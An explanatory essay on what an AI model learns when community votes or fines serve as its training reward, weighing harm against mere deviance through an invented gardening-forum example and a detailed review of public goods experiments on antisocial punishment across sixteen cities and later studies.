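# What an AI learns when peer sanctions are its reward signal

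## How a group's disapproval can become a reward signal

Groups enforce many of their rules without police or judges. Members complain about one another, downvote comments, exclude people, or pay to have rule-breakers fined. AI developers can record these reactions and use them to train a system that takes part in the group, so that it does less of whatever members disapproved of. Whether this improves the system's conduct depends on why members disapproved, and harm is only one possible reason.

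Suppose an AI model answers questions on a forum for home gardeners. In one reply it advises a member to clean mouldy pots with a mixture of bleach and vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas. In another it recommends spraying insecticide on plants in full flower, as most of the regulars do, and the spray kills bees kept by people nearby. In a third it gives every plant its Latin name, which nobody else on the forum does. In a fourth it suggests watering early in the morning, as half the members have at some time. Members downvote the bleach reply and report it. They also downvote the Latin names, which they take for showing off, and leave the other two replies alone. At the end of the week an engineer exports the votes and trains the model on them.

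The example is invented, but its parts exist. *LLUMI* (2026) trained a language model partly on upvotes and downvotes from mental health communities on Reddit. In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (2022), Krishna, Lee and colleagues put an AI agent on a photo-sharing network, where it asked people about their pictures and learned from their responses. The experiment ran for eight months and reached about 236,000 people, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

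### From votes to behaviour

The engineer would probably use reinforcement learning, which repeats a short cycle. The model writes several replies to the same question, and each reply receives a score. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is the reward signal, which training is designed to maximize.

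Suppose the gardening model uses Latin names in 40 per cent of its replies, and that those replies average −2 votes while the rest average +3. Many algorithms compare each reply with the overall average, here +1, so a typical reply with Latin names counts as 3 below average and a typical reply without them as 2 above. The algorithm then adjusts the model so that Latin names become somewhat rarer. Repeating this with fresh batches of replies almost eliminates them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a simpler variant, which scores several replies to each prompt, selects the best, and trains the model on those alone. Neither version receives the reasons for the scores, so a −2 for chlorine gas has the same effect as a −2 for Latin names.

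Votes arrive slowly, and training may call for scores on far more replies than the members will ever read. Engineers therefore fit a reward model, usually a language model itself, to judgements that people have already made, and let it score new behaviour. The usual raw material is a set of comparisons in which somebody preferred one reply to another. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, researchers commonly describe such choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

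P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. An engineer with forum data can treat the reply with more net upvotes as the preferred one.

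Turning members' disapproval into a reward signal changes it in two ways. First, it spreads to similar cases. If members voted down Latin names in a thread about roses, the reward model will probably give lower scores to Latin names in a thread about tomatoes, which nobody has voted on. Second, minority disapproval gets lost, because a single fitted score has to cover everyone's preferences. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a high reward as a sign that most people think the response is good, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the underlying preferences as noisy and possibly different from person to person. If 60 beekeepers and 600 other gardeners vote on the insecticide reply, the beekeepers, who bear the loss, cast one vote in eleven.

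A chatbot user's approval enters training in much the same way, but it is a different kind of reaction. A user who presses the thumbs-down button is judging a service, while forum members are judging a participant, often by rules they expect one another to keep, and may have to live with the consequences of what the participant does. Sanctioning a fellow member can also take money or effort, or provoke a grudge, which a private rating seldom does. A third person hurt by the chatbot's advice may have no way to rate it. Developers can make up for this with additional signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained on users' reactions alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with the safety model based on expert annotators' judgements. A forum's vote count does not measure harm separately.

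### Harm and deviance

A peer sanction is a penalty or sign of disapproval that one member of a group imposes on another, such as a fine, a downvote or exclusion. The members can be AI agents. *MoltNet* (2026) examined a month of activity by 148,000 agents on MoltBook, a forum for AI agents. It found that agents wrote objections to posts that broke a community's habits, and that they posted more after one of their own posts had drawn many upvotes.

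A norm is a rule that a group's members expect each other to follow and are willing to enforce. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, base their account of norms on sanctions. They call a behaviour normative when it is encouraged, or its opposite discouraged, by a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval that holds among strangers generally. A pattern is conventional when people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent. These definitions don't refer to harm. Leibo and colleagues accept that what a community judges appropriate is therefore often arbitrary, and that the same process that helps people live together can also stabilise bad behaviour.

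Harm means a loss caused to others. Deviance means departure from what the group usually does, whether or not it hurts anyone. Deviance doesn't always break a norm, since a member who posts only at four in the morning is unusual but breaks no rule. But when members regularly punish an unusual act that hurts nobody, as with the Latin names, they are enforcing what the research literature calls a "silly rule".

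Crossing harm with deviance gives four kinds of act.

| Kind of act | Example from the forum | If sanctions follow harm | If sanctions follow deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and unusual | Advice to mix bleach and vinegar | Penalty | Penalty |
| Harmful and common | Advice to spray insecticide on open flowers | Penalty | No penalty |
| Harmless and unusual | Latin plant names | No penalty | Penalty |
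| Harmless and common | Advice to water in the morning | No penalty | No penalty |

The two right-hand columns agree on the bleach and the watering, so those replies can't show whether members are reacting to harm or to deviance. An engineer who checked only those replies would conclude that the votes track harm. The columns differ on the insecticide and the Latin names, so those replies show which one the votes follow. On this forum, the votes match the deviance column in every row.

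An act can harm the person who punishes it and still benefit the group. Suppose one of the gardeners sells insecticide. A reply that advises members against spraying reduces his sales, so he downvotes it. Only he is harmed, but a model that learned from his downvote would stop giving a warning that the rest of the forum could use. The claim that sanctions follow harm is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies who is harmed.

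### A game with measurable harm

On a real forum these losses are hard to measure. Experimental economists avoid the difficulty with the public goods game, in which each player keeps money or puts it into a shared pot that pays everyone equally. In the version that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide at the same moment how many to contribute. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including anyone who put nothing in. A player's earnings for the round are

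earnings = (20 − own contribution) + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

A player gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute, so they always earn more by keeping everything. But each contributed token returns 1.6 to the four players together, so the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

If all four players contribute 20 tokens, the pot holds 80 and each player earns 32. If one of them contributes nothing, that player is a free rider, someone who contributes little and still takes a share of the pot. The pot then falls to 60 and pays each player 24 tokens, which is all the three contributors end with. The free rider also kept 20, and so ends with 44. Each contributor has lost 8 tokens and the free rider has gained 12, so the group's total has dropped from 128 to 116.

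In the punishment version, players then see what the others contributed and can assign deduction points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. If all three contributors assign 2 points to the free rider, he loses 18 tokens and finishes with 26, which is less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. The contributors drop to 22 each. The punishment destroys 24 tokens, twice as many as the free riding did, and leaves the group with 92. The group recovers this loss only if the free rider starts contributing, which takes two rounds if he gives all 20 tokens each time.

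All four kinds of act from the table can occur in this game. Giving nothing is harmful and unusual when the others give 20, and harmful and common when nobody gives. The harm is the same in both cases, because each token a player withholds deprives the other three of 1.2 tokens in total, whatever they contribute. Giving 20 is harmless, even generous, and unusual when the others give 5, and harmless and common when everyone gives 20. Experimenters can also change the payoffs so that the customary contribution is wasteful. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* did this and found that punishment can sustain a norm that leaves the group worse off.

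### Why peer punishment looked like a force for good

In the experiments that made this game famous, however, the option to punish greatly increased contributions. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in groups of four and with the payoffs given above. Punishment had a different price: each point removed 10 per cent of the target's earnings for the round, and the punisher paid from 1 token for one point up to 30 tokens for ten. If everyone were selfish, nobody would pay to punish, and the option should have made no difference. In groups that stayed together, average contributions in the final round were 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it. In groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round, the figures were 1.9 and 12.3. Players who had received points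 for giving less than their whole endowment gave more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases in the stable groups and 78 per cent in the reshuffled ones. The punishment option left groups poorer at first, but the stable groups earned more with it from the fourth round onward, and by the last round their advantage was about 20 per cent.

Two years later the same two economists found the pattern again and linked the punishment to negative emotions towards free riders. Cooperation flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not. Researchers came to call this altruistic punishment, since punishers spend their own money and others collect much of the benefit. Peer punishment looks attractive as a ready-made reward signal because it worked among anonymous strangers who had no authority over them and no reputation to protect.

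A downvote costs less than a fine, and this seems to matter among people. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* compared the two in a game with the same payoffs and found the result stated in its title. The difference largely disappears for a system in training, because an engineer converts both votes and fines into numbers and chooses the scale. The training algorithm acts on whatever score it receives, so it can't ignore a downvote as a person can.

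The Zurich data also bear on whether players punish harm or deviance, though they do not settle it. In the stable groups, each token a player gave below the others' average drew about 0.4 more punishment points, while giving more than the average had no systematic effect on punishment. This favours harm, because players who disliked difference as such should have punished departures in both directions. But players in stable groups judged a shortfall against their own group's average, and the level of that average made no significant difference to the punishment. By Fehr and Gächter's estimates, a player who gave 10 tokens could expect roughly four more points in a group that averaged 20 than in one that averaged 10, although the withheld tokens cost the others the same amount in both. On this pattern, free riding that everyone shares would go largely unpunished. The reshuffled groups punished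 a given shortfall more severely where the average was low, perhaps because some players wanted to raise the standard.

Some players also received punishment points despite contributing more than the average. In a footnote, Fehr and Gächter list possible reasons, including error, the wish to earn more than others, and revenge by free riders on the people who had probably punished them. Herrmann and colleagues later named the behaviour antisocial punishment, a term that covers any punishment of a player who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

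## Sixteen cities: who gets punished in the same game

Fehr and Gächter discussed the punishment of generous players only in a footnote, but other laboratories observed it too. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, documented it in several experiments and named misdirected punishment as one reason sanctions often bring a group little or no net gain. Still, the option to punish had always raised contributions in comparable experiments with stable groups in the United States and Western Europe, and it was not yet known whether it would do so elsewhere.

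Herrmann and colleagues ran the game in 16 cities, with 1,120 undergraduates and real money. The students were similar in age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class homes and usually didn't know one another. Choosing such similar people made it less likely that a difference between two cities merely reflected who had signed up. The number of students per city ranged from 40 in Melbourne to 152 in Samara, Russia.

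Each student stayed in one group of four throughout. The groups played ten rounds without punishment and then ten with it (Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, 2010, *Culture and cooperation*). Practice may therefore have affected the second half, but the order was the same in every city, so practice alone doesn't explain why the cities differed. In the punishment rounds, players could give each groupmate 0 to 10 deduction points, and nobody found out who had punished them.

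The table gives the average contribution in each city, in tokens out of 20, over the ten rounds of each half.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| St Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
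| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |

Without punishment, contributions in the highest and lowest cities differed by 6.6 tokens, and contributions fell over the rounds in almost every city. With punishment, the gap grew to 12.3 tokens, from 5.7 in Athens to 18 in Boston. The option to punish produced a statistically significant increase in contributions in 11 of the 16 cities.

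When nobody could punish, students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston, and those in Melbourne gave the least of all, so we can't use these figures to divide the cities into cooperative and uncooperative ones. The large differences appeared once players could fine each other, so the explanation must involve how they used the fines.

### Reading the punishment chart

Herrmann and colleagues show who punished whom in a bar chart with one row for each city. Each bar's length is the average number of tokens players spent on punishing a groupmate, and its position shows the deviation, which is the groupmate's contribution minus the punisher's. If a player gave 12 tokens and a groupmate gave 5, the deviation is −7, and whatever she spends on punishing him counts toward the bar for −10 to −1. If he gave 20, the deviation is +8, and her spending counts toward the bar for +1 to +10.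 Separate bars cover deviations of more than 10 tokens in either direction and a deviation of zero.

The bars on the left, for negative deviations, count as punishment of free riding because the target gave less than the punisher, while those on the right, for zero and positive deviations, count as antisocial punishment. In Boston, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing a groupmate who had given 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens punishing one who had given at least 11 less. The averages include players who spent nothing, so 0.96 could mean that nearly everyone spent a token or that one player in ten spent nearly ten.

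The chart classifies each punishment by comparing the target's contribution only with the punisher's. Punishing a player who gave 12 tokens therefore counts as punishment of free riding if the punisher gave 20, but as antisocial punishment if the punisher gave 5.

The cities look fairly similar on the left, where the differences between them are only weakly significant, but they differ greatly on the right. Students in some cities hardly ever punished a groupmate who had contributed as much as they had or more, while students in others punished such groupmates as harshly as free riders. Muscat, Athens and Riyadh had the most antisocial punishment and Boston the least.

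### What the extra punishment did to contributions

Among the 16 cities, those with more antisocial punishment had lower average contributions. The rank correlation is −0.90, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. These cities also gained less from the punishment option (−0.76). The seven cities at the bottom of the table are all among the eight with the most antisocial punishment. The eighth is Seoul, where contributions nevertheless rose by 6.8 tokens.

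One reason for the link may be that antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute. Raising her contribution from 5 to 20 tokens costs a player 9 tokens, once her share of the larger pot is counted. If she expects four deduction points for giving 5 and none for giving 20, the increase saves her 12 tokens in fines, leaving her 3 tokens better off. If she expects four points whatever she gives, the increase saves her nothing and she loses the 9 tokens. Consistent with this, Herrmann and colleagues found that low contributors raised their contributions less per point received in cities with more antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.87). They suggest that another reason may be that people differ in how ashamed they feel when fined for giving little.

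A correlation across 16 cities can't establish that antisocial punishment caused the low contributions. In cities where antisocial punishment was later higher, students already contributed less in the first punishment round, before anyone had been punished (correlation −0.78). Some of the difference therefore came from what students expected or were used to. Comparing groups within the same city still shows only an association, but it gives better evidence because differences between cities can't affect the result. Among groups in the same city that started at similar levels and punished free riders equally, each extra point of average antisocial punishment was associated with players contributing about 1.3 fewer tokens each in the remaining rounds.

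Herrmann and colleagues then examined two features of each society that might predict antisocial punishment. The first, norms of civic cooperation, was measured by how strongly people in a national survey condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The second, the rule of law, was measured by an index covering confidence in contracts, police and courts, and the likelihood of crime. Antisocial punishment was harsher where either score was low. Free riders were also punished more harshly where civic norms were strong, but their punishment had no significant link with the rule of law.

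These links are suggestive, but the evidence for them is weaker than the number of students implies. The statistical tests treat each group of four as an independent case, although both indicators have only one value per country and the study covered only 15 countries. There are also clear exceptions, such as Turkey. Balliet and Van Lange (2013), in *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, scored 17 countries on the same three survey questions and found that Turkey had the strongest civic norms, yet Istanbul was among the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers, in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment*, add that a readiness to punish contributors could instead lead to weak institutions, or that both could have a common cause.

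### Antisocial punishment of people who give little

If two players each give 5 tokens and one fines the other, the fine counts as antisocial, even though its target withheld 15 tokens and so cost the other three players 18 in total. The fine is unusual only in that the punisher withheld the same amount. In a city such as Athens, where the average contribution was under 6 tokens, a player could easily match or exceed the punisher's contribution and still give little.

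Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, compare the target with the group's average instead of with the punisher. They call punishment "perverse" if the target gave the average or more. Suppose four players give 2, 6, 14 and 18 tokens, an average of 10. If the player who gave 2 punishes the one who gave 6, the act is antisocial but not perverse. The reverse holds if the player who gave 18 punishes the one who gave 14.

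Fu and Putterman used the data from all 16 cities to estimate how a player's contribution changed in the next round for each point received. The examples in the table use the four players just described.

| Example | Antisocial? | Perverse? | Change in target's next contribution, per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 punishes 6 | No | No | +0.62 tokens |
| 2 punishes 6 | Yes | No | +0.23 tokens |
| 18 punishes 14 | No | Yes | −0.06 tokens (no clear effect) |
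| 2 punishes 14 | Yes | Yes | −0.37 tokens |

Antisocial punishment was thus followed by higher contributions when its target had given less than the group average, and by lower ones when the target had given the average or more. This makes sense because players didn't know who had punished them but did know where they stood in the group, so someone below the average could take the punishment as a complaint about giving too little. When a below-average contributor was punished, the punisher had in fact given more than the target in about 90 per cent of cases in the cities with high cooperation, and in 75 per cent in the less cooperative ones.

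Even without punishment, high contributors tend to drift down towards the average and low contributors up, which could explain part of this pattern. When Fu and Putterman allowed for this drift, each punishment point was still associated with an increase of 0.52 tokens for players below the average and a decrease of 0.20 for the others. Perverse punishment was followed by significantly lower contributions in all of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment except Athens. Among the other eight, contributions fell significantly only in Bonn, and they rose in Nottingham.

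The choice of line makes little difference when comparing cities, because a city with a large share of antisocial punishment almost always had a large share of perverse punishment too (the correlation was 0.93). It matters a good deal when judging a single sanction, as the second row of the table shows.

Both lines are relative, but the harm depends only on how many tokens a player withholds. *Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024) therefore reanalysed the same data by the target's absolute contribution. For every extra token a player gave, others generally spent between 0.05 and 0.10 tokens less on punishing that player. Giving more did not attract more punishment overall in any city. In Riyadh and Muscat there was no significant relationship, so a player there could not expect to avoid fines by being generous. In the other 14 cities, players who withheld more, and so did more harm, still tended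 to be punished more.

Players who gave nothing also punished fellow free riders more often and more severely than they punished people who gave all 20 tokens, again except in Riyadh and Muscat. Andrews also found that in many cities contributors were no more likely to punish than free riders were. Willingness to contribute and willingness to punish seem to be largely separate traits.

### Revenge

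Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was a likely explanation for antisocial punishment in most cities, though they allowed that other motives might matter too. A free rider who receives punishment points can't see who assigned them, but high contributors are the obvious suspects, and the free rider can punish them in the next round. The data offer some support for this, since across all the cities, players who had received more points in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next. Within individual cities, the effect was highly significant in seven and weakly significant in two more.

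*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) disputes this reading because, of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, only Samara and Seoul showed a significant link between receiving points and punishing contributors in the next round. Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St Gallen all showed the link, although they had little antisocial punishment to explain. Small samples probably don't fully explain why the link was missing elsewhere, since Boston showed it with only 56 students.

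The same paper reports a new experiment with 192 students in Haifa. Some stayed in fixed groups for six rounds with punishment, while the rest never met the same person twice. If players punish contributors to get back at those who fined them, they should spend less on it when they won't meet those people again. But players spent about as much in both conditions. The number of punishment points a player received in one round also didn't predict how much that player spent on punishing contributors in the next.

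Neither result is decisive. The reshuffled condition had only five independent sessions, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and a test that covers only the previous round can't detect a longer grudge. But Bryson and colleagues found antisocial punishment in the first punishment round, when nobody had anything to avenge. Revenge probably explains part of the behaviour, but apparently not why some cities had so much more of it than others.

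### Rivalry

A player may also want to end up ahead of someone else. Each deduction point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, so the punisher gains 2 tokens relative to the target. The punisher gains nothing relative to the average of the other three players, because that average also falls by 1 token. Rivalry therefore explains antisocial punishment only if the player wants to beat a particular person. It does explain why players would fine someone who gave the same amount as they did, since the two have equal earnings and a deduction puts the punisher ahead.

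If rivalry is the motive, antisocial punishment should become less attractive when it costs the punisher as much as the target. *Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013) reviews experiments that varied the price, with mixed results. In a Swiss study, antisocial punishment disappeared when both sides lost the same amount. In a study of Dutch speakers, it made up 28 per cent of all punishment when the target lost three times as much as the punisher, about 20 per cent when the losses were equal, and 13 per cent when the punisher lost three times as much as the target. American free riders who punished contributors ignored the price. Rivalry can therefore explain only the part of the punishment that disappears as it gets more expensive.

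Sylwester and colleagues favour a broader version of the idea, in which people punish to gain status. Bryson and colleagues support this indirectly with computer simulations of evolving groups, where antisocial punishment became established only if it brought the punisher some benefit beyond the money at stake. They suggest this benefit could be status. But nobody in the 16 cities could see who had punished whom, so punishing others could not raise a student's status during the game. If status is the explanation, the students must have brought the habit from settings where punishers are visible.

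### Resentment and suspicion

A very generous player can make others look bad and provoke their hostility. Psychologists call this hostility do-gooder derogation, and Herrmann and colleagues list it among the possible motives. If it is a motive, people who give little should punish people who give a lot, and the punishment should increase with the target's generosity.

The first part of this prediction fits Andrews's finding that low contributors were more willing than high contributors to punish players who gave all 20 tokens. But Herrmann and colleagues report that in most cities antisocial punishment became milder as the target's contribution rose, which contradicts the last part. Someone who resents being shown up should be angriest with the player who gives everything, so resentment can't be the main motive in those cities, though a minority may still feel it.

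Players may also punish unusual generosity because they are suspicious of it. In bargaining experiments, some people reject offers that are better than fair, perhaps because they wonder what the other side wants in return. A student who sees a stranger contribute all 20 tokens may react the same way. The contribution data can't distinguish suspicion from resentment, since both would lead players to fine the most generous contributors, and the same evidence counts against both.

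### Conformity

Conformity is most directly relevant to the difference between harm and deviance. If players expect everyone to contribute the same amount, they will probably punish anyone who gives less or more. Someone who gives 20 tokens when others give 8 would be breaking a rule, even though the others profit from the extra tokens.

Many students punished both lower and higher contributors. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* sorts the players in each city by whom they punished over the whole game, and calls those who punished both "norm-keepers". In Boston, 41 per cent of players never punished, 45 per cent punished only people who gave less than they did, and 10 per cent were norm-keepers. In Athens, 10 per cent punished only lower contributors and 55 per cent were norm-keepers. In most cities, few players punished only higher contributors.

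Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019), in *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, reached a similar result with a different method. They used a statistical model that groups players by similar punishment behaviour, without defining the groups in advance. It found one type that punished only free riders and a second that punished both free riders and contributors. The second type made up 35 per cent of all students, ranging from 44 to 59 per cent in the Arabic-speaking and formerly communist countries and from 18 to 22 per cent in the English-speaking, Protestant European and East Asian ones. In the version they published in 2020, they treated the 17.7 per cent who never punished as a separate type, and the second type made up 30.3 per cent.

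The classification explains why cities differed so little in how they punished free riders and so much in how they punished contributors. Both types fine free riders to a similar extent, so the mix of types affects only how much contributors are punished. Groups made up entirely of two-way punishers also earned 41 per cent less than groups in which everyone punished only free riders.

Punishing in both directions isn't proof of conformity, however. A player who gives 10 tokens might fine a free rider in the third round out of anger and a generous groupmate in the seventh out of revenge, and would still count as a norm-keeper. The opportunities to punish in both directions also depend on a player's own contribution, since no one can give more than a player who always gives 20 or less than one who always gives nothing. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* acknowledges that a dislike of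 unequal earnings could produce the same behaviour. A player who pays to fine a free rider ends up poorer than a fellow contributor who leaves the fining to others, and may deduct points from that contributor to avoid falling behind.

A stricter test of conformity is whether players punish others more the further those players' contributions are from their own. In Haifa they did, whether the target had given more or less than the punisher. But in most of the 16 cities, the players who gave the most received the least antisocial punishment, which conformity doesn't explain. It also can't explain why players punished others who gave exactly the same as they did, unless the punishers thought both of them should have behaved differently.

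Some players may instead fine contributors to make them give even more, which would fit these last two facts better. Bryson and colleagues found cases in which the lowest contributor in a group punished the second-lowest, apparently to push up the other's contribution while continuing to free ride. Whatever they contribute themselves, players with this aim have good reason to fine someone who gives 5 but little reason to fine someone who already gives 20. Their motive may be hypocritical, but it leads them to fine people who are withholding tokens.

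No single motive explains all the evidence, and the players' choices alone aren't enough to identify the motive for a given fine. To separate a dislike of difference from a reaction to loss, experimenters have to change what is normal in a group while keeping the harm the same.

### Evidence from outside the sixteen cities

University students are an unusual group, and all 16 cities belong to large, developed societies. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his co-workers had meanwhile taken experiments to small-scale societies, including communities that live by hunting and gathering. Gächter and colleagues describe this work as relying mostly on simple bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Rejecting a poor offer is a form of costly punishment because both people lose money.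 In a related game, an uninvolved third person can pay to fine someone who divides the money unfairly.

Behaviour in these games varied widely between societies, and much of the variation was associated with how far people depended on markets, how large their communities were and whether they belonged to a world religion. The work therefore supports the finding that the same rules can produce different sanctions in different places. It is weaker evidence about antisocial punishment. A person who rejects a low offer is reacting to an unfair division that leaves him worse off, and a single round of bargaining involves no group contributions, so nobody can be punished for contributing more than the others.

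Balliet and Van Lange's meta-analysis is closer to the game in the 16 cities. It combines 83 experiments, with 7,361 people in 18 countries, that compared public goods games with and without peer punishment. On average, punishment raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations, a moderately large effect. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and correcting for signs of this bias lowered the estimate to 0.57. The effect was larger in stable groups, in longer games, and in countries where more people say that most others can be trusted.

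This is only partly independent confirmation, because the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues is the only one in the analysis for 10 of the 18 countries. Trust also explained only about 11 per cent of the variation when Balliet and Van Lange considered it alone. Saudi Arabia had the third-highest trust score of the 18 countries but showed no benefit from punishment. The analysis measures how much people contributed but not whom they punished, so it can't show whether antisocial punishment was responsible where the benefit was small.

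Russia is one of the few countries with substantial separate evidence, which shows the risk of assigning a country a single number. The effect in Samara was 0.39, but estimates from six other Russian samples, totaling 966 people, ranged from −0.17 to 0.18. Participants in those six samples played only one round, in groups of three, so punishment could influence contributions only if people anticipated it. The design seems to matter a great deal, because the effect was about 0.3 in two Swiss samples where people also played a single round, compared with more than 1.2 in both Swiss cities of the sixteen-city study.

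The later papers by Andrews, by Bruhin and colleagues and by Fu and Putterman all reanalyse data from the original 1,120 students, so their agreement on the basic pattern shows only that it doesn't depend on one way of analysing the data. The Haifa experiment is a small replication with new students. They contributed about as much as those in Samara and Minsk, and in both conditions about a third of them punished lower and higher contributors alike.

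### What the cities can't represent

The study used one set of students per city and one city per country, except in Switzerland. Gächter and colleagues warn that other social groups in the same society might behave quite differently. They also sorted the cities into six cultural regions and estimated that region accounted for 3.9 per cent of the variation in contributions when players couldn't punish and 21.3 per cent when they could. But a student's group of four accounted for 35.4 per cent in the punishment rounds, so an observer would learn more about a student's contributions from how their groupmates behaved than from their region.

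The cities' positions in the table are therefore a poor guide to national character. The table shows how some students behaved towards strangers, under one set of prices, before 2008. Gächter and colleagues state that their analysis can't explain where the cultural differences come from.

The results may depend as much on the players being strangers as on where they lived. Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in societies that researchers class as collectivist, where people live much of their lives within close networks of family and friends. They suggest that students there were more likely to see anonymous groupmates as outsiders, and to retaliate when an outsider fined them. If so, the same students might seldom punish a generous classmate or neighbour, and an experiment among people who know each other could rank the cities differently.

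## Experiments that separate harm from difference

A free rider in a cooperative group costs the other players money and also behaves differently from them. To find out which of these the others punish, experimenters can include an unusually generous player, who leaves everyone else better off.

### Groups that want to expel a generous member

Craig Parks and Asako Stone found this case by accident in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group* (2010). Their first study was about members who abuse a shared resource, but participants also wanted to expel members who gave a lot and used little.

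WSU News, the news service of Parks's university, describes the set-up. The participants were psychology students who believed they were in groups of five. Each had a pool of points to keep or trade for meal vouchers, and giving up points also improved the group's chance of winning money. The other four members were fictitious. Most traded one point for each voucher, but one often made a lopsided trade that was either greedy (many vouchers for no points) or unselfish (few vouchers for many points).

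Most students said afterwards that they wouldn't want to work with the greedy member again. A majority also rejected the unselfish member, who had improved everyone's chance of getting the money. They often said this person made them look bad or was breaking the rules, and occasionally they suspected an ulterior motive.

Two follow-up studies repeated the result and ruled out the explanation that the unselfish member seemed confused or unpredictable. In a fourth study, people wanted the unselfish member out of the group whether they saw the member as a rule breaker or thought the member set an undesirable standard.

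Only the complaint about rule-breaking is clearly an objection to deviance. People who worry about the standard a generous member sets expect that they will have to give more or look selfish by comparison. They expect a private loss even though the group gains, like the insecticide seller who downvotes good advice. Parks and Stone therefore show that people reject members who do the group no harm, but not that they reject them purely for being different.

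The students also gave up nothing by saying they would rather not work with someone, and they never had to do without the generous member's points. But some players in the 16 cities paid to fine generous groupmates, and *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social penalties for helping others, reports similar results from games in which players vote to evict someone.

### How uniform the others are

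Irwin and Horne (2013), in *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment*, tested the role of deviance more directly by varying how similar the other members' contributions were. They reasoned that a generous player breaks a stronger pattern when everyone else gives the same amount.

Baylor University's *"Big Givers" Get Punished for Being Nonconformists, Baylor Research Shows* (2013) describes an experiment in which each of 310 participants received 100 points, which counted towards winning a gift card, and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally. Participants saw four other contributions, made their own, and then saw a sixth member's. The other five members were computer programs. Contributions averaged 50 points, but the last member gave either 10 or 90. Participants could then punish members by giving up 1 point for every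 3 they took away, and they rated from 1 to 9 how much they wanted each member to stay.

Both versions of the last member were 40 points away from the average, but the high contributor added much more to the others' earnings than the low one. With six members and a doubled pot, each contributed point gives every member a third of a point, so a contribution of 90 gives each of the others 30 points and a contribution of 10 gives each about 3. The last member is more deviant when the other contributions are uniform than when they are scattered, but that member's choice has the same effect on everyone's earnings in both cases.

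Participants punished the generous member more when the others had all behaved alike. This uniformity made no difference to how they treated the stingy member, who frustrated people in every condition, as Irwin said in The Baylor Lariat's *Excellence can put strain on social relationships* (2013). This is good evidence that some people will pay to punish unusual behavior even when it benefits them.

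In the same interview, Irwin said that feeling inadequate beside a generous member did not explain the result, and that the norm was the only predictor left after controlling for such feelings. Four months later, the university's announcement still quoted him listing jealousy and looking bad as possible reasons. Both statements can be right if these feelings help explain why people punish generosity at all but not why they punish it more in uniform groups.

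The participants met the generous member only once, and the experimenters explicitly offered them the chance to punish, which may have prompted fines that nobody would otherwise have thought of. Irwin also suggested that if the contribution were very large, participants' wish to benefit from it might outweigh their desire to punish. So the experiment shows that deviance can attract punishment, but not how often it would in a group whose members depend on one another.

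A rule can also tell people to punish generosity, but it may not work as well as a rule against selfishness. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes experiments that House and Silk organised with children in the United States, Germany, India, Peru, Argentina and Ecuador. The experimenters presented either punishing selfish choices or punishing generous ones as the right thing to do. In four of the six societies, children were more likely to punish selfishness, a pattern that appeared by about age 9 or 10. The instruction to punish selfishness also had the stronger effect in those societies. Children seem to weigh a new rule against what they already know about local norms, so a group can't get them to punish every kind of behaviour equally easily.

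### How common free riding is

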